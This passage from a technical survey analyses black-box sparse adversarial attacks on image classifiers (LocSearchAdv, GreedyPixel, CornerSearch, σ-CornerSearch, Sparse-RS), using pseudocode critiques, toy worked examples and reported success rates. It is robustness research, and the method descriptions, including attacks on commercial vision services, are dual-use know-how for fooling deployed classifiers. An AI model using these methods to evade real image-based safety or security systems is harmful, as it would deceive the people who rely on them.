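The published pseudocode appears to sort the probes in the wrong order. It sorts them by the probability of the correct class in descending order and takes the first t, which would select the least harmful pixels. According to the text, pixels that cause a larger decrease are more useful. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017) kept the descending sort and added a targeted version that is also reversed, since it selects the pixels that leave the target's probability lowest when it should raise that probability. Both sorts would be right if the score were the drop in probability instead of the probability itself. The AdverTorch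 code sorts in ascending order, which matches the text.

### The probe and the final change differ

The attack doesn't give the selected pixels the values it tested. A probe may go out of range, but the final image has to be valid, so LocSearchAdv multiplies each value of a selected pixel by r = 1.5 and wraps the result round if it leaves the range. With a lower bound LB and an upper bound UB, the new value is

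- 1.5v + (UB − LB) if 1.5v < LB,
- 1.5v − (UB − LB) if 1.5v > UB,
- 1.5v otherwise.

AdverTorch uses a range from −0.5 to 0.5. Multiplying a value of 0.2 by 1.5 gives 0.3. A value of 0.4 would become 0.6, so it wraps round to −0.4, and black, at −0.5, becomes a light grey at 0.25. In the 2017 paper, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan justify wrapping by saying that it keeps values closer to the originals than simple rounding would. That seems inconsistent with the formula, because cutting 0.6 off at 0.5 would move the pixel by 0.1, while wrapping moves it by 0.8. Wrapping does have the advantage that it always changes a white pixel, which would stay white if its new value were cut off at the limit.

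But for very dark and very bright pixels, the probe and the final change go in opposite directions. The probe makes a black pixel "blacker than black", and the attack then turns it light grey. If the model responded linearly and darkening a pixel lowered the correct class's probability, brightening that pixel would raise the probability, so the search would be choosing the wrong pixels. The attack still succeeds often, either because finding a sensitive place matters more than the direction of the change, or because the attack changes enough pixels for some of the changes to work.

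LocSearchAdv also has no real acceptance rule. It changes the five selected pixels and continues from the new image even if the correct class has become more likely. It can change a pixel a second time after 30 rounds, but it has no step for restoring a pixel to its original value.

An attacker can't send the out-of-range probes to an online service that accepts only image files. AdverTorch's version clips its probes to the valid range by default, so a black pixel stays black when probed. Most of an MNIST image is black, so most probes on it change nothing. By default the code also runs for only 10 rounds, and each round starts again from the original image, so the changes don't accumulate. Results obtained with these defaults would be weak evidence about the attack that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested.

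### What it does on the four-pixel classifier

The small classifier from the earlier sections, with margin m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc, shows what probing can and can't detect. In each round, a simplified LocSearchAdv tests every black pixel by turning it white, then chooses one to leave white. With two classes and logits of m/2 and −m/2, the probability of the correct class starts at 95%.

| Round | Probe a | Probe b | Probe c | Probe d | Choice |
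|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 88% | 95% | a |
| 2 | already white | 50% | 50% | 73% | b (tied with c) |
| 3 | already white | already white | 5% | 50% | c |

The attack succeeds after changing three pixels, although changing b and c alone would have been enough. Each probe measures the true effect of the whole change, so the measurement in round 3 includes the full interaction between b and c. In round 1, both pixels are still black, so probing either one alone can't measure their joint effect. The search chooses a instead and keeps it to the end.

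JSMA needed all four pixels here because it changes two at a time, and LocSearchAdv would also need all four with t = 2. The real attack changes five pixels per round based on a separate probe of each, so it ignores any interactions among them.

The simplified search makes nine probes, only one fewer than trying all ten candidate sets of one or two pixels. On a real image, the search makes far fewer probes than trying every candidate set would.

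### From error rates to success rates

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report the error on the whole test set before and after the attack. To get a success rate, one has to remove the images that the model misclassified anyway. Their CIFAR-10 model was a Network-in-Network, a convolutional design with small networks inside its layers. Its error rose from 11.65% to 97.63%, so the attack broke 97.63 − 11.65 = 85.98% of all images. The model had originally classified 100 − 11.65 = 88.35% correctly, and the success rate is

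85.98 / 88.35 = 97.32%.

The correction is small on CIFAR-10 but larger on ImageNet. The ImageNet network, VGG CNN-S, misclassified 58.27% of the photographs before the attack and 93.59% under attack. The second figure is nearly as high as the CIFAR-10 result, but the attack succeeded on 84.6% of the photographs the network had originally classified correctly.

For comparison, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that shifts every value in the image by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. The success rates in the table are calculated from their error rates in the same way. Half of their smaller networks used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training and use.

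| Images and network | Error without attack | Error under LocSearchAdv | Success, LocSearchAdv | Success, FGSM | Pixels changed by LocSearchAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network with batch normalization | 11.65% | 97.63% | 97.3% | 66.8% | 3.75% |
| CIFAR-10, same design without it | 16.54% | 97.89% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 3.24% |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network with batch normalization | 0.33% | 91.42% | 91.4% | 1.3% | 2.24% |
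| STL10, Network-in-Network without it | 35.47% | 52.65% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 1.17% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 84.6% | 65.3% | 0.43% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 47.9% | 72.1% | 0.55% |

The share of changed pixels is based only on successful attacks. It equals about 38 pixels on CIFAR-10, 18 on MNIST and 216 on VGG CNN-S. The 750-pixel limit is very loose for small images, since it allows changes to 73% of a CIFAR-10 image and 96% of an MNIST digit, compared with 1.5% of an ImageNet photograph.

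LocSearchAdv did much worse on larger images in two cases. On VGG-19, a deeper network than the other three ImageNet models, it fooled fewer than half of the correctly classified photographs, and FGSM did clearly better. On STL10, which has 96 × 96 pixel photographs, FGSM's success rate was more than 50 percentage points higher when the network had no batch normalization. This may be partly because the search moves slowly across the image. After the first round it only looks within five pixels of its latest changes, so it needs more than 20 rounds to get from the centre of an ImageNet photograph to the edge. If the first five pixels it changes lie in an unhelpful region, the attack may spend most of its rounds there.

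The comparison with FGSM is also weak evidence for LocSearchAdv, because FGSM takes only a single gradient step. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan conclude that their attack is more effective, and it did fool more images in most of their tests. But on VGG networks with batch normalization, FGSM produced no adversarial images for CIFAR-10, MNIST or two other collections. LocSearchAdv fooled the same MNIST network on 93.5% of images, so FGSM was a poor test of a network that was far from robust. FGSM was much faster, taking 0.01 seconds per CIFAR-10 image against 0.68 for LocSearchAdv.

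### Harder goals and unfamiliar networks

Some evaluations count an image classifier as correct if the right class is among its top few guesses. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan therefore also tried to push the correct class out of the top two, three or four. On CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, the error under attack fell from 97.89% for the top guess to 60.00% for the top four, while the share of changed pixels rose from 3.24% to 7.27%. Pushing the correct class below four others is hard on CIFAR-10 because the dataset has only ten classes.

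For targeted attacks, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that the success rate varied widely by target class. The search made the model classify 71.6% of images from other classes as "bird" but only 20.9% as "frog".

They also took attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled one Network-in-Network and tested them on versions with different learning rates, filter sizes or numbers of layers. Between 25% and 43% of the images fooled these networks too. An attacker could therefore prepare images on a similar model without querying the real one, but most of them would fail. Retraining a network on attacked images improved its resistance to new attacks by only 1–2%.

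The number of queries is harder to determine because the squares being searched usually overlap. A square reaching five pixels in each direction contains 11 × 11 = 121 positions, so five squares contain at most 605 candidates. An average successful attack on CIFAR-10 changes 38 pixels, which takes about eight rounds and up to roughly 4,300 queries. The 2017 paper suggests that the number of changed pixels also bounds the average number of queries, but it can't be an upper bound, because the first round alone takes 102 queries.

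### Does the search rediscover the saliency map?

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan argue that each round implicitly approximates the gradient. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) likewise describes LocSearchAdv as a black-box variant of JSMA that estimates the gradient numerically. The paper adds that a defender can easily disturb these estimates by making the model partly random, for example with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

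To test the idea, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the pixels that LocSearchAdv changed on ImageNet with a saliency map of each image. The saliency of a pixel was the largest absolute derivative of the correct class's probability over its three channels. On average, over 23% of the changed pixels were among the 10% with the highest saliency. Random pixels would overlap by 10%. Treating the roughly 200 changed pixels of an image as independent draws, they calculated

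z = (0.23 − 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 6.12,

which means that the overlap is about six standard deviations above chance.

However, the pixels are not independent. LocSearchAdv looks for new pixels next to its old ones, and salient pixels also tend to cluster, so one region can produce many matches by chance. If each group of five pixels carried only as much information as one independent draw, z would fall to 2.7. A fairer baseline would use random clusters of the same size and shape, placed where the search usually ends up.

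Even at face value, the result means that up to 77% of the chosen pixels are outside the top tenth of the map. The evidence supports Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's claim that the search "rediscovers part of" the salient pixels, but probably nothing stronger. The disagreement doesn't necessarily count against the search, since its probes measure the effects of the large changes that a sparse attack makes.

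### GreedyPixel: a fixed order with careful testing

The attack in *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of a surrogate, a different network that the attacker has full access to, to set the order in which it visits the pixels. It then queries the real model to choose what to do with each pixel.

The attack computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin once, at the original image, and sums its absolute values over each pixel's three colour channels. It then visits the pixels in descending order of this sum. At each pixel it tries all eight combinations of the lowest and highest allowed value per channel, which are the eight corners of the RGB cube if the size of the change is unlimited. It keeps the best combination if that lowers the real model's margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. This takes eight queries per pixel, or 8,192 for all 1,024 pixels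 of a CIFAR-10 image.

GreedyPixel corrects two weaknesses of LocSearchAdv. It tests the exact value it will use, and it never accepts a change that makes the attack worse. However, it follows a list of pixels drawn up before the first query, so it can't choose pixels based on its latest query results, as LocSearchAdv does.

Wang and colleagues state that after one full pass no single-pixel change can lower the margin further, but this is guaranteed only once a whole pass has changed nothing. Suppose the margin is 3 + b − c − 3bc and the attack tries b first. Whitening b would raise the margin from 3 to 4, so the attack rejects it. Whitening c then lowers the margin to 2. Whitening b would now lower it to 0, but the attack doesn't try b again until a second pass. An attack limited to a few pixels stops long before it completes a pass with no changes.

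### GreedyPixel's own results

Most of Wang and colleagues' experiments let each value change by at most 4/255, which makes the attack an l∞ attack that happens to leave many pixels unchanged. In that setting, GreedyPixel fooled a standard CIFAR-10 model on all images with an average of 1,997 queries. With a limit of 20,000 queries, enough to visit 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, it fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 60.0% of images. With 400,000 queries, the rate rose to 99.9%.

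In the same setting, success depends heavily on the order. On the ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of images with a random order, 60.0% with the surrogate's order, and 86.1% with an order from the model's own gradient. The surrogate's order is therefore only slightly better than a random one. The true gradient helps much more, and one would expect a gradient to be reliable for changes this small.

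Without a limit on the size of the changes, Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with BruSLe, a black-box sparse attack based on Bayesian optimization.

| Model | GreedyPixel, success | GreedyPixel, mean queries | BruSLe, success | BruSLe, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 100.0% | 318 | 98.7% | 367 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 980 | 98.0% | 913 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 100.0% | 1,620 | 98.6% | 1,509 |
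| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 99.9% | 477 | 99.3% | 391 |

Only BruSLe had a pixel budget, of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, so these rates don't show that GreedyPixel is the stronger sparse attack. At eight queries per pixel, GreedyPixel's 318 queries correspond to about 40 visited pixels, and its 980 queries to more than 120. GreedyPixel leaves some of the pixels it visits unchanged, but Wang and colleagues note that BruSLe alters fewer pixels.

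The gap in budgets is even wider in their tests on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. GreedyPixel fooled these models on 83–93% of images and BruSLe on 57–76%. GreedyPixel used all 20,000 queries, enough to visit every pixel of the image twice, instead of stopping at the first error, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that change only a few pixels.

GreedyPixel's changes were harder to notice than BruSLe's. In a study, 30 participants judged 20 of 50 ImageNet examples indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 2 of 50 for BruSLe. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 4 and 0. Wang and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and AWS Rekognition, with at most 400 queries and 50 pixels per image. The services' confidence in the correct class dropped, sometimes to zero, but Wang and colleagues give no success rate.

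Wang and colleagues include an option, off by default, to refresh the pixel order during the attack. In their version, the attack also goes back to the top of the list each time. With small changes on CIFAR-10, doing this every 100 pixels cut the black-box success rate from 100% to 40.0%, probably because the attack kept revisiting the same pixels and never reached the others.

### A fixed order under a fixed budget

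*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GreedyPixel under a strict pixel budget, using the target model's own gradient instead of a surrogate's and cutting GreedyPixel's list to the top k pixels to stay within the budget. GreedyPixel did far worse than Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients.

| Model | Pixel budget | Robust accuracy, GreedyPixel | Robust accuracy, Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
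| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 61.1% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10 | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine robust models | 20 | 48.2–69.4% | 5.8–18.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 42.2% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, four robust models | 50 | 19.0–58.6% | 6.5–40.3% |

Because the list is cut to impose a budget, GreedyPixel can't replace a useless pixel in the top five with the sixth, whereas the original attack would have moved on to it. A version that continued down the list until it had changed k pixels would probably do better.

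Still, the test suggests that GreedyPixel's weak point is its choice of pixels. GreedyPixel tries all eight corners at every pixel it visits and keeps only real improvements, so poor colour choices are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. On the four-pixel classifier, the gradient at the black image ranks a first and b or c second. With a budget of two, GreedyPixel visits only those two pixels, however many passes it makes, so it never tries b and c together.

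## Ranking single-pixel changes and sampling combinations (CornerSearch)

CornerSearch, a black-box minimum-norm attack that Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, ranks single-pixel changes before combining any of them. GreedyPixel also ranks its options first, but CornerSearch then tests many random combinations from the upper part of its ranking, so a top-ranked change doesn't automatically become part of the attack.

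### Testing every pixel at every corner

The attack first creates every image that can be made by setting one pixel of the original to one of the eight corners of the RGB cube, or to black or white if the image is greyscale. This gives 8,192 images for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 1,568 for an MNIST digit. The model scores all of them, and if it misclassifies any, the attack stops with a single changed pixel.

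This step is exhaustive, so if it finds nothing, no single pixel at a corner colour can fool the model. If the attack then succeeds with two pixels, two is the minimum for corner colours, though a single pixel with an intermediate colour might still work. When the attack succeeds with three or more pixels, that number may not be the minimum, because the attack tests only a sample of the combinations.

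If no single change is enough, CornerSearch sorts the changes by how far each one moves the model towards a particular wrong class. Let z be the image after one change, c the class that the model originally predicted, and r a wrong class. The attack sorts all the changes by

f_r(z) − f_c(z),

where f_r and f_c are the logits of the two classes. It does this separately for every wrong class, and makes one more list using the highest wrong logit, whichever class that belongs to. With ten classes, this gives nine targeted lists and one untargeted list. An attacker who sees only probabilities can get the same numbers from log p_r − log p_c, because taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit.

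The separate lists matter because two changes can each lower the margin without lowering it further when combined. Suppose a model has the classes "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the image shows a cat. Changes p and s both raise the score for "dog", while change q raises the score for "truck".

| Changes made | Cat | Dog | Truck | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| p | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
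| q | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| s | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| p and q | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| p and s | 5 | 5.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The top two entries in the untargeted list are p and q, but together they achieve no more than either does alone. The attack succeeds with p and s, which top the list for "dog".

### Drawing from the top of the list

CornerSearch keeps only the top N changes of each list. Croce and Hein used N = 100 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. To build a candidate with k changes, the attack draws k ranks at random, and the probability of drawing rank i is

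P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

With N = 100, the top change has a probability of 1.99% and the last one 0.01%, so the attack draws the first 199 times as often as the last. Adding up the probabilities of the first n ranks gives

P(1) + … + P(n) = (2Nn − n²) / N² = 1 − (1 − n/N)².

Of the 100 ranked changes, the top 10 get 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the draws and the top 50 get 1 − 0.5² = 75%, compared with 10% and 50% if every rank were equally likely. The preference for the top is therefore fairly mild. Picking two ranks uniformly at random and keeping the better one would give the same distribution.

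The attack applies all k changes to the original image at once and checks the label. It starts with k = 2 and tries a batch of candidates from every list. If none succeeds, it raises k by one, up to 50 in the experiments on small images. It returns the first image that the model gets wrong.

The formula can produce the same rank twice. A list can also contain several corners of the same pixel, since a pixel that matters when turned white may also matter when turned yellow. A candidate with k draws can therefore change fewer than k pixels. In the extreme case, a list of 100 changes would cover only 13 different pixels.

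### Thirty draws on the four-pixel classifier

On the toy classifier, with margin m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc, the single-pixel tests rank the pixels a, b, c, d, with b and c tied. With N = 4, CornerSearch samples the four ranks with probabilities 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. A candidate with k = 2 has these possible outcomes:

| Pixels drawn | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 27.3% | 0 |
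| a and c | 16.4% | 0 |
| b and c | 11.7% | −1 |
| a and d | 5.5% | 1 |
| b and d | 3.9% | 2 |
| c and d | 2.3% | 2 |
| the same pixel twice | 32.8% | 1 to 3 |

Each attempt has a 2 × 5/16 × 3/16 = 11.7% chance of drawing the successful pair. The chance of drawing it at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.883³⁰, or about 98%. JSMA and the simplified LocSearchAdv both select pixel a in their first step and keep it in every later step. CornerSearch also draws pixel a more often than any other, but each candidate starts from the original image, so earlier draws don't affect it.

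On an image this small, sampling takes 34 queries (four single tests and 30 draws), while trying every set of one or two pixels takes only ten. Favoring the top of the list doesn't help here either, because the best single change isn't part of the solution. Equal probabilities would give b and c a slightly better chance, 12.5%.

The ranking becomes useful when most pixels don't matter. Suppose the image has 96 more pixels that, like d, have no effect, and N is 100. CornerSearch then has a 0.077% chance of drawing b and c together, compared with 0.02% if all ranks were equally likely. Over 1,000 draws, this raises the chance of success from 18% to 54%.

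### Why not repeat the test after every change?

Croce and Hein considered a greedy alternative, which would make the most effective single-pixel change, test every single-pixel change again from the new image, and repeat. They rejected it because it would need too many queries (about 8,000 more per step on CIFAR-10) and because a poor choice in the first steps would harm all the later ones. Sampled candidates also don't depend on each other's results, so a graphics card can process them in large batches, whereas a greedy or evolutionary attack must finish one step before starting the next.

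Because CornerSearch draws each candidate independently, it can't use a failed candidate to improve the next one. If five changes bring the margin almost to zero, a small adjustment might be enough to make the attack succeed, but CornerSearch discards the candidate and draws five new changes. This matters more as k grows. The chance that every draw comes from the top ten is 0.19ᵏ, which is 3.6% for two draws, 0.02% for five and about one in 16 million for ten. Many candidates with ten or more changes therefore contain both strong and mediocre ones.

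### Do the effects of single pixels add up?

If the effects of the changes added up exactly, the best k changes to different pixels towards a given class would be the top k in that class's list, and an attacker could apply them without sampling. Sampling is useful because the effects don't add up exactly, but it works only if they add up roughly, since the attack never draws a change that is too weak on its own to reach the top N.

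This ranking can fail when pixels matter only in combination. If the toy classifier's margin is changed to 3 − 2a − 4bc, b and c have no effect separately but together produce a margin of −1. In a 1,024-pixel image where only a, b and c affect the margin, b and c are tied with more than a thousand useless pixels. If ties are broken at random, the probability that both reach the top 100 is below 1%. If either is missing from the list, the attack can't find the pair, however many combinations it samples.

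*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the effects of adding a pixel to an attack, removing one, and swapping them by doing both at once. Across 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the sum of the two separate effects had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of the swap, so interactions within a single swap seem to be small.

This supports CornerSearch only indirectly. The measurements start from images that an attack has already changed in many places, and each swap involves only two pixels, whereas CornerSearch measures the effects of changes on the original image and then combines up to 50 of them. The high correlation may also come mainly from the removals, which can have much larger effects than the additions. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, removing a random pixel from the attack raised the margin by 0.27 on average, while adding one of the pixels that the gradient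 ranked highest lowered it by only 0.07. The sum could then predict the effect of the swap well even if the removal changed the effect of the added pixel.

### Results on digits and small photographs

Croce and Hein trained a Network-in-Network with batch normalization on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They compared CornerSearch with JSMA, LocSearchAdv and three other attacks. One of the three, the Pointwise Attack, starts from an image that already fools the model and restores pixels to their original values. The other two, Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack and SparseFool, both use gradients.

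| Attack | MNIST, success | MNIST, mean pixels | MNIST, median | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, mean pixels | CIFAR-10, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 9.21 | 7 | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |
| Pointwise Attack | 92.35% | 8.82 | 8 | 100% | 4.63 | 3 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.44 | 12 | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 87.9% | 46.04 | 44 | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.92 | 46 | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |
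| LocSearchAdv | 91.39% | 17.56 | not given | 97.32% | 38.4 | not given |

On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch needed a median of two pixels, compared with 47 for JSMA. Its first step tests every single-pixel change to a corner colour, so when it returns two pixels, no single-pixel solution with a corner colour exists. It therefore found the exact minimum for corner colours in at least half of its successful attacks. The older attacks needed more pixels largely because of their search methods, not because the model was robust.

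The LocSearchAdv figures come from different networks of the same design. Croce and Hein copied them from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's results because neither the attack's code nor its models were available. On CIFAR-10, the new network had an error rate of 9.38% and the old one 11.65%. That difference is unlikely to explain why LocSearchAdv needed an average of 38.4 pixels and CornerSearch 2.75, but a comparison on the same network might give a somewhat different gap.

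CornerSearch's lead is weaker on MNIST, where the Pointwise Attack had a slightly lower mean but failed on about three times as many images. A comparison at a fixed pixel budget accounts for the failures. Croce and Hein report one for two other unprotected networks, using 500 images from each dataset and including PGD₀, their version of projected gradient descent for pixel budgets.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, MNIST, k = 15 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10, k = 10 |
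|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| PGD₀ | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Pointwise Attack | 25.6% | 15.2% |
| SparseFool | 41.2% | 57.0% |

PGD₀ was stronger on MNIST, and also on the MNIST Network-in-Network for every tested budget of four pixels or more. This fits the weakness of independent sampling. On CIFAR-10, two or three pixel changes are usually enough, and a few thousand draws can find them. An MNIST digit typically takes about seven, so improving one set of pixels is probably more useful than drawing new sets.

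Random sampling hardly affects the attack's overall results. Over ten runs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, and the median number of pixels changed stayed at seven on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10.

CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 9.8 seconds on MNIST. MNIST took longer even though ranking its single-pixel changes needs only about a fifth as many queries, probably because the attack had to try more values of k. SparseFool was faster, at 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, while the Pointwise Attack took more than 20 seconds and Carlini and Wagner's attack took almost five minutes.

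Croce and Hein also tracked the changes through the layers of the unprotected CIFAR-10 network from the second comparison. CornerSearch changed 0.21% of the input values on average, or about two pixels. In the last hidden layer, 19.45% of the values differed from those for the original image, and the differences were larger. Each layer combines values from several places in the previous one, so a change at a single point spreads through later layers.

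### Larger photographs and the number of queries

Ranking all the changes takes many more queries on large images. On a 224 × 224 photograph, CornerSearch uses 401,408 queries before it tests its first combination. Croce and Hein tried it on Restricted ImageNet, the simplified collection with nine broad classes, and raised the limit on k to 1,000. The network, a ResNet-50, correctly classified 89 of the 100 photographs they used.

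CornerSearch fooled the network on 83 of the 89 photographs and SparseFool fooled it on all 89, but CornerSearch's median pixel count was about half of SparseFool's. With a limit of 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 57 photographs (64.0%), SparseFool on 44 (49.4%) and PGD₀ on 35 (39.3%). This order is plausible, but the sample is small.

CornerSearch got the better result but took far longer, averaging 953 seconds (about 16 minutes) per photograph compared with 17 seconds for SparseFool. Croce and Hein point out that SparseFool has access to the network's gradients and CornerSearch doesn't. Working without gradients is little advantage to someone testing their own model, who already has them.

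On CIFAR-10 the ranking takes 8,192 queries, and the number of queries the sampling adds depends on how one reads the method. The published pseudocode draws 1,000 candidates from every list for each value of k. With ten lists and 49 values of k, this could add 490,000 queries for an image that resists the attack. When Croce and colleagues later compared CornerSearch with Sparse-RS, they reported a CIFAR-10 query budget of just over 17,000 for CornerSearch, with 1,000 draws per class. This figure only makes sense if the code spreads those draws over all the values of k.

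On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, Croce and colleagues gave CornerSearch about 600,000 queries per photograph, two thirds of them for the ranking. Changing at most 50 pixels, it raised the error of two standard networks to 82.0% and 72.0%. Sparse-RS did better by 16 and 24 percentage points, with at most 10,000 queries. CornerSearch was tested on only 100 photographs and Sparse-RS on 500, but the gaps are too large for the difference in samples to explain.

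The test settings may have lowered CornerSearch's success rate. The attack divided 200,000 draws equally among 1,000 classes, so each class got 200, and most had no realistic chance of becoming the prediction. Sampling only for the ten or twenty most likely classes would have given each one thousands of draws. Croce and colleagues also note that CornerSearch is designed to change as few pixels as possible, while the test measured success within a fixed budget.

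But even with more draws per class, CornerSearch usually fails when it needs to change many pixels. In a targeted test with randomly chosen target classes and a budget of 150 pixels, it could use 50,000 draws for a single class. It succeeded on 3.0% and 2.0% of photographs, while Sparse-RS reached 98.2% and 95.6% with fewer than a quarter of the queries. Pushing a photograph into an arbitrary class probably takes dozens of changes that work together, and the effect of each change alone on the original image doesn't reliably predict their combined effect.

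Later attacks are therefore better tests of robustness at a fixed budget than CornerSearch. Sparse-RS beat it in both of these ImageNet tests, and in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* the gradient-guided search GRS was at least as strong as Sparse-RS in all 18 main settings. Unlike the newer searches, CornerSearch begins by testing every change of a single pixel to a corner colour, so it shows with certainty whether one such change is enough.

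### Limiting changes to places where they are hard to see

A pixel set to a corner colour is usually easy to spot. SparseFool can make changes less visible by limiting the change in every channel value to the same amount δ. Croce and Hein object that a fixed limit doesn't account for differences between parts of the image. Even a slight change stands out in a clear sky, so δ has to be very small everywhere, including in grass or fur, where a larger change would go unnoticed.

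Their alternative is the σ-map, which gives every pixel its own limit. For channel j of pixel i, let hᵢⱼ be the standard deviation of three values: the pixel's own and those of its left and right neighbours. Let vᵢⱼ be the same for the neighbours above and below. The map is

σᵢⱼ = √min(hᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ),

and the new value of the pixel has to be

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ.

The constant κ sets the overall strength. In the main experiments it was 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for MNIST, where a slightly different formula applies.

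Taking the smaller of the two standard deviations protects both flat regions and straight edges. The table shows one channel with a value of 0.5 in three surroundings, with κ = 0.4.

| Surroundings | Left and right | Above and below | h | v | σ | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat region | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 only |
| Vertical edge | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 only |
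| Texture | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.082 | 0.286 | 0.443 to 0.557 |

In a flat region, the values don't vary in either direction. Along a vertical edge, they differ from left to right but not from top to bottom, and a single altered pixel would interrupt the line. The minimum is zero in both cases, so the attack can't change the pixel. In a textured area, the values vary in both directions, and a modest change blends in. The square root enlarges small values more than large ones in relative terms. Without it, the permitted range in the last row would shrink to 0.484–0.516.

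All three channels of a pixel share the same λ, so they become brighter or darker together, which changes the pixel's intensity much more than its colour. If σ is the same in all three channels, the colour's saturation does not change. Because the formula multiplies the old value, a black pixel in a colour image stays black. For grey images, Croce and Hein add λᵢσᵢ to the old value instead, since there is no colour to preserve.

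σ-CornerSearch works like CornerSearch but ranks fewer options. It tests each pixel only at λ = κ and λ = −κ, the brightest and darkest permitted versions, which takes 2,048 queries for a CIFAR-10 image instead of 8,192. It then samples combinations from the same distribution.

### What the weaker changes cost the attacker

The restricted attack fails much more often, even with a far larger pixel budget. The next table covers the same two unprotected networks as the fixed-budget comparison above. It also includes σ-PGD, which applies projected gradient descent under the σ-map limits.

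| Attack | MNIST, pixel budget | MNIST, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, pixel budget | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 15 | 9.2% | 10 | 2.2% |
| σ-CornerSearch | 50 | 80.4% | 100 | 52.4% |
| σ-PGD | 50 | 49.2% | 100 | 27.6% |

Without an attack, the networks correctly classify 99.17% of MNIST test images and 88.38% of CIFAR-10 test images. Of these correctly classified images, σ-PGD succeeds on roughly 50% for MNIST and 69% for CIFAR-10, while σ-CornerSearch succeeds on only about 19% and 41%. Croce and Hein's statement that their less visible attacks succeed on 50–70% of images for standard models therefore applies only to σ-PGD.

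Each change is now much smaller, so an attack usually needs many more of them. In one CIFAR-10 example from the published version of the paper, Croce and Hein changed 0.2% of the pixels (about 2) with plain CornerSearch, 1.2% (about 12) with a fixed limit of δ = 0.1, and 7.9% (about 81) with the σ-map. Independent sampling does worst on combinations this large, which probably explains much of σ-CornerSearch's disadvantage against σ-PGD.

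σ-PGD pays for its higher success rate with more visible changes. It always uses the whole pixel budget, while σ-CornerSearch often stops after a few pixels. Croce and Hein also suspect that σ-PGD tends to brighten one pixel and darken the one next to it, which creates a noticeable contrast. Lowering κ makes its changes harder to see but reduces its success rate.

Croce and Hein call the results of σ-CornerSearch "imperceivable", and in their enlarged examples the altered pixels are much harder to find than those of the other versions. But they support the claim only with example images and did not test whether observers could tell altered pictures from originals. Wang and colleagues later ran such a test for GreedyPixel.

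## Random swaps kept only when they help (Sparse-RS)

Sparse-RS keeps the best set of pixels it has found and tries to improve it by exchanging a few pixels at a time. CornerSearch instead builds every candidate from scratch, so it discards sets that almost fool the model. Croce and colleagues released Sparse-RS, a score-based attack, in 2020 and published it in 2022. It is a form of random search, a method from the 1960s that proposes a random change to the current solution and keeps the change only if it improves the result.

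### One step of the search

Sparse-RS starts by picking k pixels at random, setting each to a random corner of the RGB cube and querying the model. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick some of the changed pixels and an equal number of unchanged ones, both at random.
2. Restore the first group to their original values and set the second group to random corners.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if the loss has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous one.

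In an untargeted attack the loss is the margin. In a targeted attack it is the cross-entropy of the target class, which falls as that class becomes more probable. The search ends when it succeeds or runs out of queries.

The support always contains exactly k pixels. A pixel keeps its colour while it stays in the support, so the attack can fix a bad colour only by dropping the pixel and picking it again later.

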